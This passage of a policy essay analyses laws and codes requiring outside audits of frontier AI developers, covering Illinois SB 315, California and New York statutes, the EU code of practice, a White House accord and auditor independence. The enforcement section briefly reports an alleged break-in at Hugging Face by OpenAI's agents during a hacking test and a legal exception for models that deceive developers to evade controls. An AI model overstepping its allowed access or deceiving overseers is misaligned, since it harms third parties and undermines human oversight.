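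- protection from dismissal for a reviewer whose findings the company dislikes

Lawmakers have been fairly willing to penalize false statements, but they have done almost nothing to protect reviewers from dismissal. Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The bill passed the state senate 52 to 5 and the house 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

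### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies its audit duty to "large frontier developers". These companies train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. From 1 January 2028, they must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year. A company that qualifies later gets 90 days before the audit duty applies.

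The framework has to cover ten subjects, including the company's danger thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks of using its models internally. The law lets the company set the thresholds and safeguards itself.

The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with the section of the law on frameworks and disclosure. That section requires the company to follow its own framework and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the audit covers conduct as well as paperwork. The auditor must also describe any material deviations and assess internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. But the auditor doesn't have to judge whether a model is safe enough to release. The audit also doesn't directly cover the duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, which is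 in a different section.

The company chooses the auditor and may pay for the work, but can't make the payment depend on the results. The auditor must have people with expertise in frontier model safety, and neither side may have a "financial interest" in the other. The law doesn't define that phrase, which clearly rules out an auditor that owns shares in the company. It is less clear whether it rules out a business partner, as Accenture is to Anthropic.

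Auditors get a right to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company can make them read the materials on its premises, restrict note-taking and require confidentiality. These limits could slow an audit, but the right is valuable because METR and other reviewers have had to negotiate access with each company.

Auditors have much less control over what the public sees. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a copy "with appropriate redactions". It can cut material to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, and must describe and justify the cuts as far as those concerns allow. The law gives the auditor no right to publish separately or to object to a cut, while METR's team inside Anthropic can say publicly that a redaction is excessive. The state's attorney general and emergency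 management agency also receive the redacted version, so they may have to press the company to see the rest.

Only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A company can incur them by skipping the audit, making a false statement or breaking its own framework. For the smallest company covered, $3 million is about 0.6% of a year's revenue, and for the leading developers it is a far smaller share. A bad audit doesn't block a release. From 2027, the law forbids a large developer to develop or deploy a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement, but the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees.

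The law also doesn't stop a company from replacing a critical auditor the next year. Its whistleblower rules, like California's, protect certain employees of the developer but not outside auditors. But the company must still hire an auditor, so it can't end outside scrutiny altogether the way Google did when it closed its 2019 council.

### California and New York

California and New York both considered requiring outside assessments but dropped the idea. A July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described amendments to SB 53 that would have implemented a state working group's recommendations on third-party assessments. The final law does not require these assessments. New York's RAISE Act originally required large developers to retain outside auditors, but an amendment removed that requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes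 AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

Only a duty to disclose remains in SB 53. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the text, shows that a large developer's framework must describe its approach to "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks". With each new model, the company must also summarize "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A company that used none can comply by saying so, but one that claims an outside review that never happened risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, and a vague claim that outside findings were "consistent with" the company's own would be hard to prove false.

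New York's RAISE Act is similar. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that developers must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model. The maximum penalties match those in Illinois. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules under the law, and the text quoted by MultiState says it may consider additional reporting requirements. The office could therefore demand better disclosure of outside reviews without another law, though requiring the reviews themselves would probably stretch its authority.

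In September 2026 California passed two more laws, which regulate auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. SB 813 requires the state to develop criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. These auditors may charge the companies they assess market rates. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) explicitly makes hiring them voluntary, but the law gives companies a reason to do so. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit to a recognized standard counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence. That may encourage good audits, or it may lead companies to buy a certificate with a future trial in mind. Even so, technology trade associations opposed an earlier draft, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

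AB 1405 is stricter about conflicts of interest. From 2029, only registered auditors may audit the controls that an AI company needs to comply with state law. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not evaluate their own work. A person who had material responsibility at the company for the subject of an audit also can't audit it for 12 months after leaving. This would help with conflicts like the one SecureBio would face if it audited xAI. Auditors must also state any material gaps in the evidence or access they had. The state can remove auditors from the registry if they break the rules.

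An earlier draft of AB 1405 would have stopped auditors from taking a job with the client for a year after an audit. The final version only stops them from seeking or accepting one while the audit is under way. An auditor who hopes to work at an AI company could therefore give it a favorable report and apply for a job as soon as the audit ends.

### The European code of practice

The European Union comes closest to requiring outsiders to test the models themselves. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators test a model for these risks, in addition to testing it themselves.

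The code lets a company skip the external evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The second is when the company searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and failed to find one. It must then allow for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The search requirement makes the code stricter than OpenAI's promise of outside evaluation "when available and feasible", because the company has to show that it looked.

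A company can decline to sign the code, but it must then show by other means that it complies with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign in July 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million, which is 200 times the highest penalty for a single violation in Illinois.

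The table shows which of the four protections each text provides.

| Law or code | Fixed trigger for outside review | Reviewer's right of access | Penalty for false statements | Reviewer's protection from dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly from 2028 | Yes | Yes | No |
| California SB 53 | None | No | Yes | No |
| California SB 813 | None | No | Auditor can lose its designation | No |
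| California AB 1405 | None | No, but auditors must report gaps | Auditor can lose its registration | No |
| New York RAISE Act | None | No | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act and code | New models, with two exceptions | Yes, for signatories' evaluators | Yes, for information given to the Commission | No |

### Washington and the White House accord

As of July 2026, the United States had no federal law on frontier AI, according to DLA Piper (2026), which suggested that the three states' similar transparency rules were becoming a national standard by default. A proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the administration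 would still need a court victory or an act of Congress to override one.

The states have partly prepared for federal action. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Illinois will let a company follow a federal rule instead of the state law only if that rule requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. Congress could still preempt the Illinois law outright. California Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, defended state action by saying that Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess the risks (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*).

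The federal government has used a voluntary agreement instead. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

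On paper, the accord has an advantage over the Illinois law because it doesn't have to wait until 2028. It also gives critics a recent promise to cite, and it may have helped produce OpenAI's November agreements with outside assessors. But a company that appoints a weak auditor, or none, faces only embarrassment. The accord also wouldn't satisfy the Illinois exemption, because it isn't legally binding.

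### Enforcement so far

A company that breaks its published framework violates SB 53. The first prominent complaint under the law came five weeks after it took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released it without safeguards against misalignment that the company's Preparedness Framework required at that level.

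OpenAI denied this, *Fortune* reported. It said that the framework's wording was ambiguous, that it had meant the safeguards to apply only when a model also had long-range autonomy, and that this model had not shown such autonomy. That may well have been the company's intent, but a duty to follow a framework constrains a developer much less if the developer can resolve an ambiguity in its own favor after a release. An independent audit could have established how OpenAI's staff had understood the rule before anyone complained, but California doesn't require one. There is no public sign that the state penalized OpenAI over this complaint.

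In November California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and dozens of other incidents. In December it was still too early to say what the case would achieve. SB 53 may not help the state much with the break-in itself, because its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe (more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in property damage). The one exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI's agents were in a hacking test at the time, and the two sides could argue at length about what that test was designed to elicit.

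If the state relied on SB 53, and a court treated each of the 80 alleged incidents as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $80 million. The court's findings could still matter more than the penalty. Attorneys general can also win concessions without such a law, as they did in OpenAI's restructuring.

The Illinois audit requirement is untested because the duty hasn't begun. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that lawmakers moved the start from 2027 to 2028, and that other amendments on auditors' qualifications, the content of audits and proprietary information addressed concerns from Anthropic and others. A decent justification for the delay is that it gives people about a year and a half to build auditing expertise that hardly exists yet, as MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points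 out.

### Auditors paid by the company they audit

The strongest objection to relying on the law is that a company can comply with the Illinois law by hiring the most agreeable qualified auditor it can find. Financial auditing has had this problem for decades. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year, after Andersen had approved its misleading accounts for years.

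Client payment doesn't always corrupt an audit, however. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, studied whether auditors who earned more from struggling clients were less willing to warn that those clients might fail. They found no significant link. They argued that this is because auditors' fear of lawsuits and reputational damage outweighs their wish to keep one client happy.

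That reply is weaker for AI. A large accounting firm has thousands of clients, so losing one does little harm. Only a handful of developers meet the Illinois thresholds, so an AI auditor that loses one client may lose a large share of its business. Lawsuits are also less of a threat, because the Illinois law gives private citizens no new right to sue. Reputation may still keep auditors honest, because an organization like METR would lose most of its value to everyone if people stopped believing it.

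Congress responded to Enron with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, required a committee of independent directors to choose the auditor, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors' work. Illinois has copied little of this. Management can choose the auditor, and no public body routinely checks the audits. California's registry comes a little closer, because it lets people report misconduct by auditors and the state investigate.

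Inspections find a lot of bad work. In its 2024 inspections, the PCAOB found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in 39% of the audits it reviewed, down from 46% the year before. Inspectors deliberately pick many of the riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. But these auditors had professional standards that took decades to develop and knew that inspectors might check their files, and AI auditors will have neither when they start in 2028.

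The best evidence for a remedy comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less. The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment alone.

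Illinois could try something similar fairly easily. Its emergency management agency will already collect fees from large developers to pay for administering the law, and lawmakers could let it collect audit fees the same way and assign the auditors. Random assignment would be harder because so few organizations are qualified, and some of them would have conflicts of interest at several developers. Even so, an auditor that didn't depend on the company for its next contract would have real protection from dismissal, which no current law provides.

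### Frameworks that the company can rewrite

Better auditors would still be checking a company against rules it wrote itself. In both Illinois and California, a company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's permission. In February 2026, when California's SB 53 was already in force, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to hold back dangerous models, and nothing in the law prevented this. Under either law, a company could apparently weaken its framework, release a model under the new version the next day, and explain the change almost a month later.

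The threat of fines may give companies even more reason to keep their promises vague, at least in the document the law requires. OpenAI already has a Frontier Governance Framework for legal compliance alongside its Preparedness Framework. If companies put their more ambitious promises only in voluntary documents, auditors may have no duty to check them.

Defenders of these laws can reply that a company can no longer abandon a commitment quietly. It has to keep covering all ten subjects, follow whatever it has published and give reasons for material changes. If it breaks a rule before replacing it, an auditor in Illinois can report the violation. This improves on the voluntary system, in which outsiders sometimes discovered changes by comparing old web pages. Weakening a policy is now more embarrassing, which may be enough to prevent small changes, but a company that thinks its rivals are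 about to overtake it will probably accept the embarrassment.

To prevent that kind of retreat, a law would have to set a minimum standard that the company can't lower. The European code sets one for external evaluation, with some exceptions. The American states avoided setting one partly because nobody agrees on the right thresholds, and a bad threshold is harder to correct in a statute than in a company's policy. A more modest reform would require companies to give notice before a weaker framework takes effect, so that auditors and the attorney general could object while the old framework still applied.
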